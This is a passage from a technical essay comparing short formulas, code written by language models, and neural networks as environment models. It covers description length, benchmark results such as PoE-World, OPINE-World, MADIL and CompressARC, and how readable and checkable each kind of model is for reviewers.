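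The preferred formula matches the true one in the outer parts of a cluster, where the simulated measurements were most precise. Close to the centre, which the data did not cover, the two disagree badly. Moving ten times closer to the centre multiplies the density by about 10 under the true formula and by about 100 under the preferred one.

The description length explains why there is a limit. Let D be the typical difference between the predictions of the true formula and those of the best simpler one, and let ΔL be the extra length of the true formula in nats. With N readings and noise σ, the true formula saves about ND²/2σ² nats on the data. It has the shorter total only if this exceeds ΔL, which means

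σ < D √(N / 2ΔL)

For the drain with a real ripple 0.1 cm high, D is 0.07 cm and ΔL is about 20 nats. With 100 readings, the engineer can recover the ripple only if the noise is below about 0.11 cm. If the noise is 0.2 cm, the engineer needs about 320 readings.

A better selection rule cannot remove this limit, because the formula with the shortest description is already the most probable one under the prior. To do better, the engineer would need more data, more precise data or a better prior, such as one based on how the drain works.

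A neural network doesn't have to choose a formula, but noise still causes errors in its predictions. When a model with p adjustable numbers can represent the truth, this error is typically about σ√(p/N). (This is exact for models that are linear in their parameters.) Suppose a network behaves like a model with 30 adjustable numbers, enough to follow the ripple closely. The table compares its error with the error of the formula description length would typically select from 100 readings. All figures are in centimetres.

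| Noise | Formula selected | Formula's error | Network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | With the ripple | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.12 | Without the ripple | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| 0.30 | Without the ripple | 0.077 | 0.164 |

When the noise is low, the formula has the right structure and only three numbers to estimate, so it predicts much better than the network. Just above the limit, the formula is missing the ripple, and the network predicts slightly better. When the noise is high, the formula is wrong but still predicts better, because the network fits so much of the noise. So a formula that predicts better than a network is not necessarily the true law. A developer could reduce the network's error in the last row by stopping its training early or otherwise restricting it.

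Real search programs can fail well below the theoretical limit. Otte and colleagues counted how often methods reached a test R² above 0.999 on data generated from known laws. On 14 equations for systems that change over time, the success rate of the genetic programming system Operon fell from 86% without noise to 5% with noise at 10% of the signal, while RASR's fell from 99% to 65%. On a larger set of physics formulas, Operon's formulas grew from 70 to 89 nodes as it fitted the noise, while RASR's stayed at 34. A better search can therefore avoid much of the damage from noise. The success rates measure only accuracy, so some of the formulas counted as successes may have the wrong structure.

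### Which environments suit a short formula?

The two-tank benchmark described earlier is the closest comparison for an actual environment. The discovered equations, with 28 coefficients, were about as accurate as the better of the two neural networks, and the experts' equations were more accurate than both. The figures come from different papers, so small differences may not be meaningful. Still, they suggest that short discovered equations can compete with networks on a system this simple, and that knowing the mechanism improves accuracy more than either method does.

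In the tests by Otte and colleagues, which use physics formulas with up to nine variables, equation discovery methods did much worse on problems with more variables. Without noise, Operon reached an R² above 0.999 in 90% of runs on problems with at most five variables, but in only 47% on those with six or more. For RASR, the share fell from 87% to 22%. RASR accepts at most 11 input variables, whereas even a small grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096. A model that works from images could still include a formula, but another part, probably a neural network, would first have to turn the pixels into a few quantities such as positions and speeds. Reviewers would have to check that part as well.

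Discovered equations also tend to be more accurate when the system changes smoothly. RASR builds formulas from arithmetic, powers, roots and functions such as sines and logarithms, none of which switches abruptly at a chosen threshold. It could approximate the tank's relief valve by 2 + 2 tanh(x − 80), which rises from 0 to 4 as the level passes 80. But this gives an outflow of 3.5 cm a minute instead of 4 at a level of 81, and 0.5 instead of 0 at 79. A steeper curve would be more accurate, but finding the right steepness would require many readings near 80. PS-Tree can represent thresholds because it splits the data into regions. Its high rank for accuracy suggests that splitting is useful on real data, but its formulas are far too long to read.

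An environment model also has to stay accurate over many steps, which is a stricter test than any in SRBench. For the tank's drain, an R² of 0.999 allows a typical error of 0.03 cm a minute, which accumulates if it always has the same sign. A fuller tank drains faster, which near a level of 64 cm removes about 3% of any accumulated error each minute, so the error in the predicted level would level off at about 1 cm. In a system that amplifies small differences, such as the weather, the error would keep growing. This affects networks as much as formulas, but a formula with exactly the right structure has less error to accumulate.

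A short formula is therefore most likely to match a neural network's accuracy when the environment has about five variables or fewer, changes smoothly, and has sensors precise enough to reveal its laws. A single tank with a working valve meets these conditions. A whole plant might meet them if each tank is modeled separately and the developers already know how the tanks connect. The valve that sticks doesn't change smoothly, so it is easier to model with a program.

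## How accurate and how long are environment models written as programs?

Most systems that model an environment as a program use a language model to write the code, because there are too many possible programs to search blindly. They then test the code against recorded data.

### Writing and repairing code

The system starts with a log of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A language model reads some of them and writes a function that predicts the next state. The system runs the function on the logged transitions and sends the wrong predictions to the language model, which revises the code. The cycle repeats until the predictions match the log or the budget runs out.

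Suppose the first program for the water tank includes the pump and the drain but no relief valve. From a level of 81 with the pump at 3, it predicts 79.5, while the log has 75.5. After several predictions that are 4 cm too high, all from high water levels, the language model would probably add a condition. But the log may not determine the threshold. If the valve never opened at 78 or below and always opened at 81 or above, any threshold in between fits. The language model would probably pick 80 because engineers like round numbers. Such background knowledge lets these systems learn from little data, but it also means parts of the program may be guesses.

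WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) writes the whole environment model as one Python program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that WorldCoder needs fewer interactions with the environment than model-free reinforcement learning and less computing than an agent that plans by prompting a language model. According to another survey, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder can move to a new environment by editing its old code. The same survey describes a method by Dainese and colleagues that wrote Python models for 18 environments, using tree search to decide which candidate programs to develop.

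WorldCoder assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same result. This assumption suits simple games but not the tank, where sensor errors of 0.1 cm would make every exact prediction wrong. A model of a noisy environment has to output probabilities, or at least allow a tolerance.

Other systems give the language model less to write. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder, a system by Ahmed and colleagues. People supply the abstract concepts and operators that the planner uses, and the language model writes only the detailed transition functions beneath them.

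### A product of small programs

In PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues replace the single program with hundreds of small ones, which they call experts. The model combines them as

p(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is expert i's distribution and θᵢ is the expert's weight. The sign ∝ means that the products must still be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. An expert with a weight of 0 has no influence, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1.

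Each expert is a short Python function about one kind of object. One sets the player's vertical speed to −6 if the action is "fire" and the player is touching a platform. The system turns this into a distribution with a peak at −6 and a little probability on every other speed. When the condition is false, the function sets nothing and its distribution is flat, which leaves the other experts' predictions unchanged.

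For example, suppose one expert on the tank gives a probability of 0.9 that the relief valve is open, and another gives 0.2. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the product is 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40 for open and 0.1 × √0.8 = 0.09 for closed. Dividing 0.40 by the sum of the two products, 0.49, gives a probability of 0.82 that the valve is open.

Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. A language model reads a short stretch of the log and lists possible causes of each change, such as that touching a ladder sets a player's vertical speed to −4.
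2. The language model turns each cause into a function.
3. An optimiser finds the weights that make the logged observations most probable, with a penalty on large weights.
4. The system deletes experts with weights below 0.01.
5. The agent acts, adds what it sees to the log, and starts again.

Bad guesses do little harm in this scheme because the optimiser can give them weights near zero, whereas a bad line in a single program stays there until somebody finds and fixes it.

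Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They gave it less than a minute of recorded play for each, then let it take at most 3,000 steps of its own. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and provided no recording for it.

| Method | Pong | Pong with three balls | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 |
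| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 |
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 |

A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World typically lost by about 21 to 9. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means that the agent got past ladders, ropes and a moving skull to reach a key. The planner reached the key in five of nine attempts, with three attempts for each model.

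The table shows that a program can support useful play after very little experience, and that a neural network trained on far more experience with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, can do much better at Pong. The PPO network learns a policy, meaning which action to take in each situation. It does not predict what the environment will do, so the table doesn't show whether the program predicts better than a neural environment model would.

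The PoE-World paper compares the model's predictions only with those of other programs. On 1,000 frames of random play in Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time and WorldCoder 10%. For single attributes of moving objects, the figures were 76% and 58%. A PPO agent that first trained inside PoE-World's model needed 200,000 steps in the real game to do better than random play, while one without this training needed a million, which is indirect evidence that the model is useful.

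### What 4,000 lines mean for a reader

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code, and WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. WorldCoder's model leaves out how platforms and ladders limit movement, so the player can fly around the map, and it includes bullets that don't exist in the game. Someone who knew the game would probably notice both errors in such a short program, so it is at least easy to reject.

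The long program has as many lines as about 100 of the Java methods that developers often wrongly thought they understood, but its length exaggerates how hard it is to understand. The three experts that Piriyakulkij and colleagues print have about ten lines each and are almost identical. Each checks the action, loops over the players and another kind of object, tests whether they touch, and sets one speed. If the rest are similar, one shared helper function could reduce each expert to a single line, and the model to a table of perhaps 400 rules. Library learning algorithms search for this kind of repetition, so compression would then make the program easier to read without changing its predictions.

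Even after reading the rules, a reviewer who wants to predict, for example, how the player moves on a conveyor belt has to find every rule that sets the player's speed in that situation and combine those rules using their weights. The reviewer can ignore rules about other attributes, because the model predicts each attribute separately.

Safety properties are harder to guarantee, because every expert gives every value some probability, so their product can never rule anything out. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore add hard constraints, such as that a player touching a platform must have its feet level with the top. These constraints raised the number of successful plans from two in nine to five in nine, though they barely changed the accuracy of predictions. A reviewer could easily misread the constraints, because the model accepts a state that satisfies only one of them. The researchers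 chose this rule because the game lets a player's body overlap a platform while climbing down a ladder. A constraint that a tank's level stays below 100 would guarantee nothing if a state could pass by satisfying a different constraint.

PoE-World does not minimise description length, because its penalty depends on the experts' weights and not on how much code they contain. A ten-line expert gets the same penalty as a three-line expert with the same weight. A two-part code for the recording would probably be longer with the model than without it. At 30 characters a line and 8 bits a character, the model's 4,000 lines take about 960,000 bits, or nearly 1,000 for each frame of the recording. Each frame mostly contains the speeds of a few moving objects, which would take perhaps 50 bits to encode without a model. If the program saved 40 of those bits per frame, it would need about 24,000 frames,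 or 20 minutes of play, to offset its own length.

These figures are rough, and a better encoding of Python would shorten the program considerably. But even at 1 bit per character, the program would take 120,000 bits and the recording only 50,000. From less than a minute of play, compression would select a much shorter and probably less accurate program. PoE-World can do better because its language model already contains a lot of information about how video games work. Code lengths set with a language model would reflect that information, unlike character counts.

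### Laws that apply only sometimes

Real environments and many games have more kinds of rules and more randomness than an Atari game. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called OneLife on a version of Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. OneLife learns from a single run through the game, without rewards or goals.

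Its model is again a weighted product of small programs, here called laws. Each law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which changes a few attributes. To predict an attribute, the model combines only the laws that currently apply and affect it, and the optimiser adjusts only their weights.

The researchers tested OneLife on 23 scenarios, each built around one part of the game, and it did better than its baseline on 16. The baseline used PoE-World's method of fitting weights but OneLife's own exploration and laws, because PoE-World's code-writing step works only for Atari, so the comparison is mainly between two methods of fitting weights. The models had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, most of which broke a rule of the game. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the baseline, 8.5% for random guessing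 and 0% for WorldCoder.

OneLife was thus wrong about four times in five, though it did well on a simpler test of planning. Given two plans for each of three tasks, it ranked the better plan higher every time. For example, it correctly predicted that a player who first makes a pickaxe will collect three stones and that one who starts mining at once will collect none.

Many of the laws are easy to read. The one for making a stone pickaxe checks that the player has at least one wood and one stone, removes one of each, and adds a pickaxe. The laws for skeletons are harder to interpret. One keeps every nearby skeleton where it is, another moves every skeleton at random, and neither has a condition to separate the two cases. A reader can see the contradiction but can't tell from the code which law matters more, because that depends on the weights. The second law also picks the horizontal and vertical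 steps separately, so it allows diagonal moves. A reviewer could check whether skeletons in the real game ever move diagonally.

### How much do the reported scores show?

Mind-Studio goes back to a single program. Dong and colleagues select the most informative transitions, pack them into a compact format, and have a language model write the simulator in one pass. On Montezuma's Revenge, they report 48.7% accuracy, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World.

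The 48.7% figure counts a prediction as correct only if the player's position is exactly right, to the pixel, after the agent has held one button for eight frames. It covers only the actions that one language model chose while using the predictions to plan. In those runs, the agent reached five of eight subgoals with either program, and no more when the planner could look ahead in the real game. The table shows the same measure on states from random play, where the differences are mostly smaller. The first column is for a language model that predicted the next state without writing a program.

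| Game | Language model alone | PoE-World | Mind-Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| Assault | 0% | 33% | 98% |
| Skiing | 31% | 66% | 69% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 12% | 5% | 16% |

The language model counts as a neural predictor, although it had no training on these games. It did much worse than Mind-Studio's program on two games and about as well on the other two. A network trained on each game would be a stronger baseline.

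An average can also hide serious faults. In the planning runs on Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio's program was right 99% of the time when the player stood still and about half the time when the player moved left or right. It was never right for the jump button or for climbing down. Dong and colleagues do not report the program's length, but it is a single program with an explicit order of rules, so a reviewer could at least look for the mistake in the code for jumping.

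Code models of board games show that even near-perfect accuracy may not be enough. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Lehrach and colleagues in which a language model turns a game's written rules into Python, and a search program uses the code to choose moves. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, got the same kind of result. At Connect Four, a search program using a language model's code beat the same language model choosing moves directly, 29 games to 1.

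Aguilar Martín then left a tiebreak rule out of the description of a small war game. The rule compares the remaining pieces when the game reaches its limit. It decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players, who head for positions where it favours them. The code without this rule reproduced every transition in a sample of random games and was right about more than 98% of the states that came up in planning. But an agent equivalent to one using this code won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules.

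The chance that N random games all miss a rule that comes up in a fraction r of them is

(1 − r)^N

For r = 2.5%, this probability is 36% after 40 games and 0.6% after 200. To estimate the danger of accepting a model because it passed random tests, Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the loss from leaving the rule out.

Testing can be improved with little extra effort by including situations that a competent planner seeks out. In a game built for the purpose, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks drawn from random games and then lost every game it played. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner, four checks failed, which exposed the fault.

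In every set-up Aguilar Martín tried for the war game, the language model encoded the rules it had been told but failed to infer the missing rule from transitions, even when given more examples or examples chosen to show it. Those tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and examples that the experimenter supplied. Systems that choose their own experiments have done better.

### Games with unknown rules

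ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games in which the agent has to discover the rules, the goal and the effect of each action by playing. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system, based on WorldCoder's approach, that writes Python code to find the objects on the screen, predict the next state, recognise the goal and make plans. The system accepts a program only if it reproduces all the transitions seen so far, apart from a few details such as timers. From time to time, a separate critic looks for mistakes that this test misses, such as numbers that only work for one level's layout.

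OPINE-World also counts how often each action has each effect on each type of object. Suppose the action "right" has moved the player six times and done nothing four times. The games have no randomness, so mixed results mean that the model is missing a condition. If the four failures all happened next to a wall, splitting the cases by "wall on the right" removes the uncertainty. When no known condition separates the cases, the system has the agent experiment with those cases.

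The language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the 25 public games with this system and 1.5% without it. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. OPINE-World completed 20 of the games, or 12 when the researchers removed the part that counts effects. On July 25, 2026, only NVIDIA's NOOA ranked higher on the benchmark's community leaderboard, scoring 85.1% with a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs can therefore support good play in unfamiliar games, at least when those games are deterministic and have simple graphics. The scores measure success at the games, not how often the programs' predictions were right.

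Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of the system the same record of one game, but restricted how each could organise its code. They then changed the game and tested the programs on new transitions. The least accurate version had to keep the rules for each type of object separate, which is awkward because many events involve several objects at once. The most accurate version used separate rules where they fit and shared code elsewhere. A reviewer might prefer to read about one type of object at a time, but forcing that layout on the model could make it less accurate.

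The system also keeps plain-language notes on the evidence for each rule, the explanations it has abandoned, and open questions. These notes reduced the number of actions and revisions it needed early in learning. A reviewer could use them to see which rules have little evidence, but compression would delete them, along with any code comments.

### Choosing programs by description length

The systems described so far in this section all favour code that agrees with the log, and some then remove parts that seem useless. None of them selects its programs by description length.

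| System | What it selects code for | What the code works on |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Agreement with the log | Lists of objects |
| PoE-World | Probability of the log, with a penalty on large weights | Objects from a hand-corrected detector |
| OneLife | Probability of the log | The game's full internal state |
| Mind-Studio | Accuracy on held-out transitions | Objects from a detector, plus a description of the scene |
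| OPINE-World | Agreement with the log | Pixels, or lists of objects in some runs |
| MADIL | Description length | Coloured grids |

The exception in the table, MADIL, solves puzzles from ARC, an earlier benchmark in the same family as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how to turn the first grid of a pair into the second. The puzzles have no actions, so MADIL's programs are not environment models, but inferring a rule from examples is a similar task.

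*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) splits a grid into parts using patterns such as "background colour", "objects" and "symmetry". For one puzzle, it describes the input as having a background colour and four sections divided by lines, and the output as the shape in the top left section, recoloured to match the lines and mirrored in both directions. At each step, the search adds whichever pattern shortens the total description most.

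The total is not the usual one. MADIL minimises

L(model) + 100 × L(data | model)

With only three examples, the search would stop before finding the full rule if it used the ordinary sum. The factor of 100 has the same effect as counting each example 100 times. Ferré acknowledges that too high a factor can cause overfitting, as duplicated readings can for the tank.

MADIL solved 7.0% of the private puzzles in the ArcPrize 2024 competition. The best entry, which used a language model trained on many artificial puzzles, solved 55.5%. A 2020 program that relied on brute-force search had solved 20.6%, so the language model doesn't explain the whole gap between MADIL and the best entry.

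The programs that MADIL did find were mostly right. On 400 public puzzles, it found a program that fitted all the examples for 69, and 57 of those also gave the right answer on the test. The correct programs had 15 elements on average and at most 46, so many are about as short as the formulas in the memory test. The main problem was finding a program at all. This may be the fault of the search or of the hand-made list of patterns, and better versions of either could raise the score. (CompressARC, which applies compression to the same puzzles, uses a neural network instead of a readable program.)

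MADIL is therefore weak evidence about how well compression-based selection would work when a language model proposes the code. Generating candidate programs as PoE-World or OPINE-World does, then scoring them by description length, would show more directly how much less accurate the shorter programs are.

### Where the objects come from

A rule about players and ladders is useful only if something has already located them. For its Atari games, PoE-World relies on OCAtari, a tool that works out object positions from the game's memory. OCAtari missed some objects and got the outlines of others wrong, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected it by hand for both games. They say this work makes it impractical to run PoE-World on all the Atari games. Mind-Studio also uses OCAtari. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that its entire state would be available as text.

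A camera in a pumping station provides no such access. OPINE-World writes its own code for finding objects, but ARC-AGI-3 screens are small grids of a few flat colours. Such code would work poorly with shadows, dirt or a partly hidden gauge, so a system working from camera images would probably need a neural network to find objects.

Andreoni and colleagues take this approach in their Concept-Grounded World Models, but they supply the rules and learn only the perception. A neural network, the encoder, estimates from an image whether each cell of a grid contains an agent, a wall, lava and so on. The supplied logical rules then predict the next state. Nobody labels the cells. The training data record only whether certain things happened during a run, such as the agent reaching its goal, and the network has to learn to interpret the images in a way that agrees with the rules. For example, if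 the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the cell to its right must be a wall.

This work compares its system of written rules with LeWorldModel, a neural environment model that learns both the encoder and the dynamics. Both systems had to plan a route to the goal in Ice Slider, a puzzle where the agent slides until it hits something. With up to 20 moves, the system with written rules solved every puzzle and LeWorldModel solved 69%. With only as many moves as the shortest solution, the system with written rules still solved every puzzle, while LeWorldModel solved 3.6%.

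However, the comparison shows the value of knowing the rules, not how well a system can learn them, because the written rules were complete and correct from the start. LeWorldModel recognised the objects in a single image about as well after the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal numbers. Its errors grew as it predicted further ahead, while the exact rules introduced no new errors.

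Written rules are also easier to change. In another game, the researchers altered a door so that it opened and closed at every step. They then replaced the rules for the door and left the encoder unchanged. The system solved 95% of the test cases, while LeWorldModel, which they did not retrain, solved 7%. An engineer who replaces the tank's valve could update a written model in the same way.

The encoder still needs its own audit. During training, a network can satisfy the rule about walls by outputting that the agent is nowhere, since the rule then never applies. Andreoni and colleagues had to change the training to prevent this. They also tried two ways of converting the logic into a training signal, and with one of them the network never learned the right concepts, however much data it had. The rules and variable names were the same in both cases, so a reviewer who read only the rules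 could not have told which model worked. The reviewer would have to show the encoder images of known scenes and check whether the variable called "wall" is true where the walls are.

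## Would compression select a neural network instead?

A system that works from camera images probably needs a neural network to find objects, but a developer might hope that compression would at least select readable rules for what those objects do next. The formula L(H) + L(D|H) doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on lengths, whatever the notation. The tank network took about 12,000 bits in the earlier comparison, against 2,000 for the program, because every weight was encoded in 8 bits. Other codes never send the weights, and they can give the same network a much shorter code length.

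### Learning while decoding

A prequential code predicts each item from the earlier ones and updates the model as it goes. Suppose the engineer's log records whether the relief valve worked at each of its first eight openings, and it worked every time. Without a model, each entry takes 1 bit and the list takes 8. Suppose the engineer and the colleague agree on the rule that if the valve has worked w times in k openings, the probability that it works next time is (w + 1)/(k + 2). The first entry has a probability of 1/2 and takes 1 bit. The colleague decodes it, applies the rule, and gets 2/3 for the second entry, which takes 0.58 bits. The probabilities rise to 8/9 for the last entry, which takes 0.17 bits. All eight entries take 3.2 bits.

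Both people now have a model that gives the valve a 90% chance of working next time, although nobody sent the number 0.9. If the colleague had known this model from the start, the list would have taken 1.2 bits. The other 2 bits were needed because the colleague had to learn the model, so they are an estimate of the model's description length.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains how the same procedure works for a neural network. The sender encodes an item using the network's current prediction, then the sender and receiver each train their copy of the network on that item. If they use the same training program and random seed, their weights stay identical.

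In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier applied this to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The receiver already has the photographs and needs the labels. To save time, they retrained the network only after 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 labels.

| Code | Length (thousands of bits) | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 166 | 10% |
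| Weights at 32 bits each | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned and compressed weights | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Prequential | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential, switching between models | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The 428 million bits encode about 13 million weights at 32 bits each. Sending them takes thousands of times as many bits as sending the labels, yet the prequential code cuts the labels to about a quarter of their original length. The length of this code depends on how well the network predicts after seeing few examples, and the number of weights matters only if it affects those predictions. Large networks often predict poorly at first. This one needed 5,000 labels before its total code length fell below the length with no model, which is why switching between models helped.

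A large network can memorise random labels perfectly, but Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no set of random labels can have a short code, whatever the model. The low figure therefore doesn't come from a flaw in the measure that makes every network look simple.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the model's share of the total as the area between the learning curve and its final level. Blier and Ollivier justified this interpretation only informally. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of it, in which the extra code length from learning is an upper bound on the length of the trained weights under a code based on the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce.

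This is a problem for an audit because the short message consists of a training procedure and the data it needs, and a reviewer who decodes it gets 13 million weights. Measuring length in Python, as Ruthenis suggests, doesn't prevent this, because a short Python program can train a network while it decodes the log.

### When would a network win on the tank?

Under standard assumptions, learning a model with d adjustable numbers from N readings takes about (d/2) ln N nats. Real networks rarely meet these assumptions, but suppose again that a network behaves like a model with 30 adjustable numbers. For the 100 drain readings, learning it takes about 69 nats, while stating the square-root law takes 11, so compression easily selects the formula.

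Real tanks do not follow the law exactly, as the experiment with the kitchen container showed. Suppose the actual drain rate typically differs from the square-root law by 0.02 cm a minute, in a way that the network can learn. With errors of 0.1 cm, encoding the data with the formula then takes an extra 0.02 nats per reading. The table shows what each model adds to the length of the data, in nats.

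| Readings | Stating the formula | Formula's misfit | Formula's total | Learning the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 2 | 13 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 200 | 213 | 138 |

The network has the shorter total description length after about 6,000 readings, or four days at one a minute. The length added by misfit grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the length added by learning grows only with the logarithm of that number.

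Two things could delay the switch to the network. The receiver may not have the training program, in which case the program's length counts too. If the program has 3,000 characters at 8 bits each, compression selects the network only after about 840,000 readings, or 19 months. The search might also find a correction to the formula, and even one that took 50 nats to state would beat the network at 10,000 readings. So compression selects the network when there is plenty of data and the search has found no short expression for what the formula misses.

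### Language models as compressors

Text is a harder environment than a tank, and networks compress it best. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) compares how well standard programs and language models compress the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The table shows the compressed size as a share of the original, first without the model's weights and then with them, at 2 bytes per weight.

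| Compressor | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, used by 7-Zip | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,409% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008% |

Chinchilla encodes the text in the fewest bits, but its weights take up 140 times as much space as the text. If it compressed other text equally well, it would need to encode about 950 GB of text to beat LZMA2 with its weights included. The small Transformer beats LZMA2 on this one file, even with its weights included. It trained on the first tenth of the same text, which a sender would also be free to do. Delétang and colleagues also found that the best network size increases with the amount of text. So even a two-part code can select a neural network, and more data justifies a bigger one.

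Large language models can compress more than text. Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to less than half their original size, not counting the size of its weights. The image format PNG compressed them to 58.5%.

According to Delétang and colleagues, Transformers, including some that trained from scratch on the file they were compressing, had achieved state-of-the-art text compression by 2023. PAQ8, an older type of compressor, combines the weighted predictions of many models. Neither approach produces an account of Wikipedia that a person could read.

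### Small networks that compress

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which works on the same kind of grid puzzles as Ferré's MADIL. It also minimises a description length, but uses a neural network with 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle. The network turns an array of random numbers into a probability for every colour in every cell. The description consists of the information needed to specify the array, plus corrections that make the output match the known grids. After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes, the system uses the network's output for the missing grid as its answer.

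CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses for each. A more conventional network trained on the same information solved 0.75%, so the design works surprisingly well with very little data. A brute-force search over explicit rules solved 40% of a different set of puzzles, so these results are no evidence that networks do better here than searching over explicit rules.

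CompressARC minimises a description length that leaves out the weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, while a full 30-by-30 grid takes only about 3,000 bits without any model. A complete two-part code would therefore be much longer than the puzzle.

The result is partly readable. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. Liao and Gu found that only four of the 18 arrays feeding the network still held information after training. They decoded these into the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching directions to colours, which is roughly how a person would state the rule. But this required analysing a single successful run, and they did not explain the weights that turn the table into a picture.

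Networks can also become small enough to understand completely. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks to minimise the total description length. Its tasks include addition and artificial languages such as aⁿbⁿ, in which every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The resulting networks were small and transparent enough for the researchers to prove some of them correct for strings of any length.

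In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared this objective with the usual penalties on large weights. They encoded each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short code and 1117/50,000 has a long one, even though it is a smaller number. Each search began with a population that included a network known to solve the task perfectly, and could then change any part of that network. The table shows four of the six tasks. "Excess" is how much longer the encoded test data were than under the true probabilities, and L1 is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

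| Task | Perfect network (bits) | MDL network (bits) | MDL excess | L1 excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% |
| Tiny fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% |

These networks take fewer bits than the tank program, although the two are encoded differently. Networks this small differ from formulas mostly in notation.

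Abudy and colleagues conclude that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but the table shows two exceptions. For parentheses and brackets, the selected network was 252 bits shorter than the perfect one and took only 9 more bits to encode the training data, so it was the correct choice under MDL despite being imperfect. For the fragment of English, the selected network gave zero probability to a symbol that the grammar allows. An environment model with that fault would give zero probability to a possible event, and a safety proof based on it would not cover that event. When the researchers fixed the network's structure and searched only over the weights, this error did not occur.

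These tasks are very small. The method also cannot use ordinary gradient training to minimise the length of a fraction, because that length does not change smoothly with the fraction's value.

### A table that became a network

Engineers chose a neural network to save space in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft whether to carry on or to turn left or right, gently or sharply. Its designers had calculated a table of scores for these five actions across many situations, which took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after they reduced it to 120 million situations, the table took over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, which need it to be under about 120 MB. The table is a policy, not an environment model, but the choice between a table and a network is similar.

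In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced the table with a 2.4 MB network of about 600,000 weights. The network recommended a different action from the table in 2.02% of situations. They also tried decision trees, whose branches are explicit conditions such as "distance below some threshold", but every tree of up to 100 MB differed from the table in more than 6% of situations.

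With a list of corrections, either the network or a tree would reproduce the table's choices exactly. If the errors are scattered at random, the network's corrections take about 2.7 MB, for a total of 5.1 MB. For a tree with 6% errors, the corrections alone take 6.7 MB. Selecting by description length would therefore favor the network over all of these trees.

Replacing the table with a network made checking harder. To test whether the table always advises a turn when another aircraft is close, a computer can check every entry, because the system uses the nearest entry for any situation in between. The network's advice can change anywhere between those points, so checking only the points is not enough. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version, split into 45 smaller networks for speed, had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table. But Julian and colleagues point out that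 simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation, and recommend formal proofs. Researchers still use the 45 networks to test verification tools, as in *MUC-G4* (2025).

The program that calculated the table is probably a far shorter description than the network, but it is too slow to use on board, where the system has one second to give its advice.

### What an observer with limited computing can learn

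Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add this kind of time limit to description length. Among all programs P that run within a time T, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

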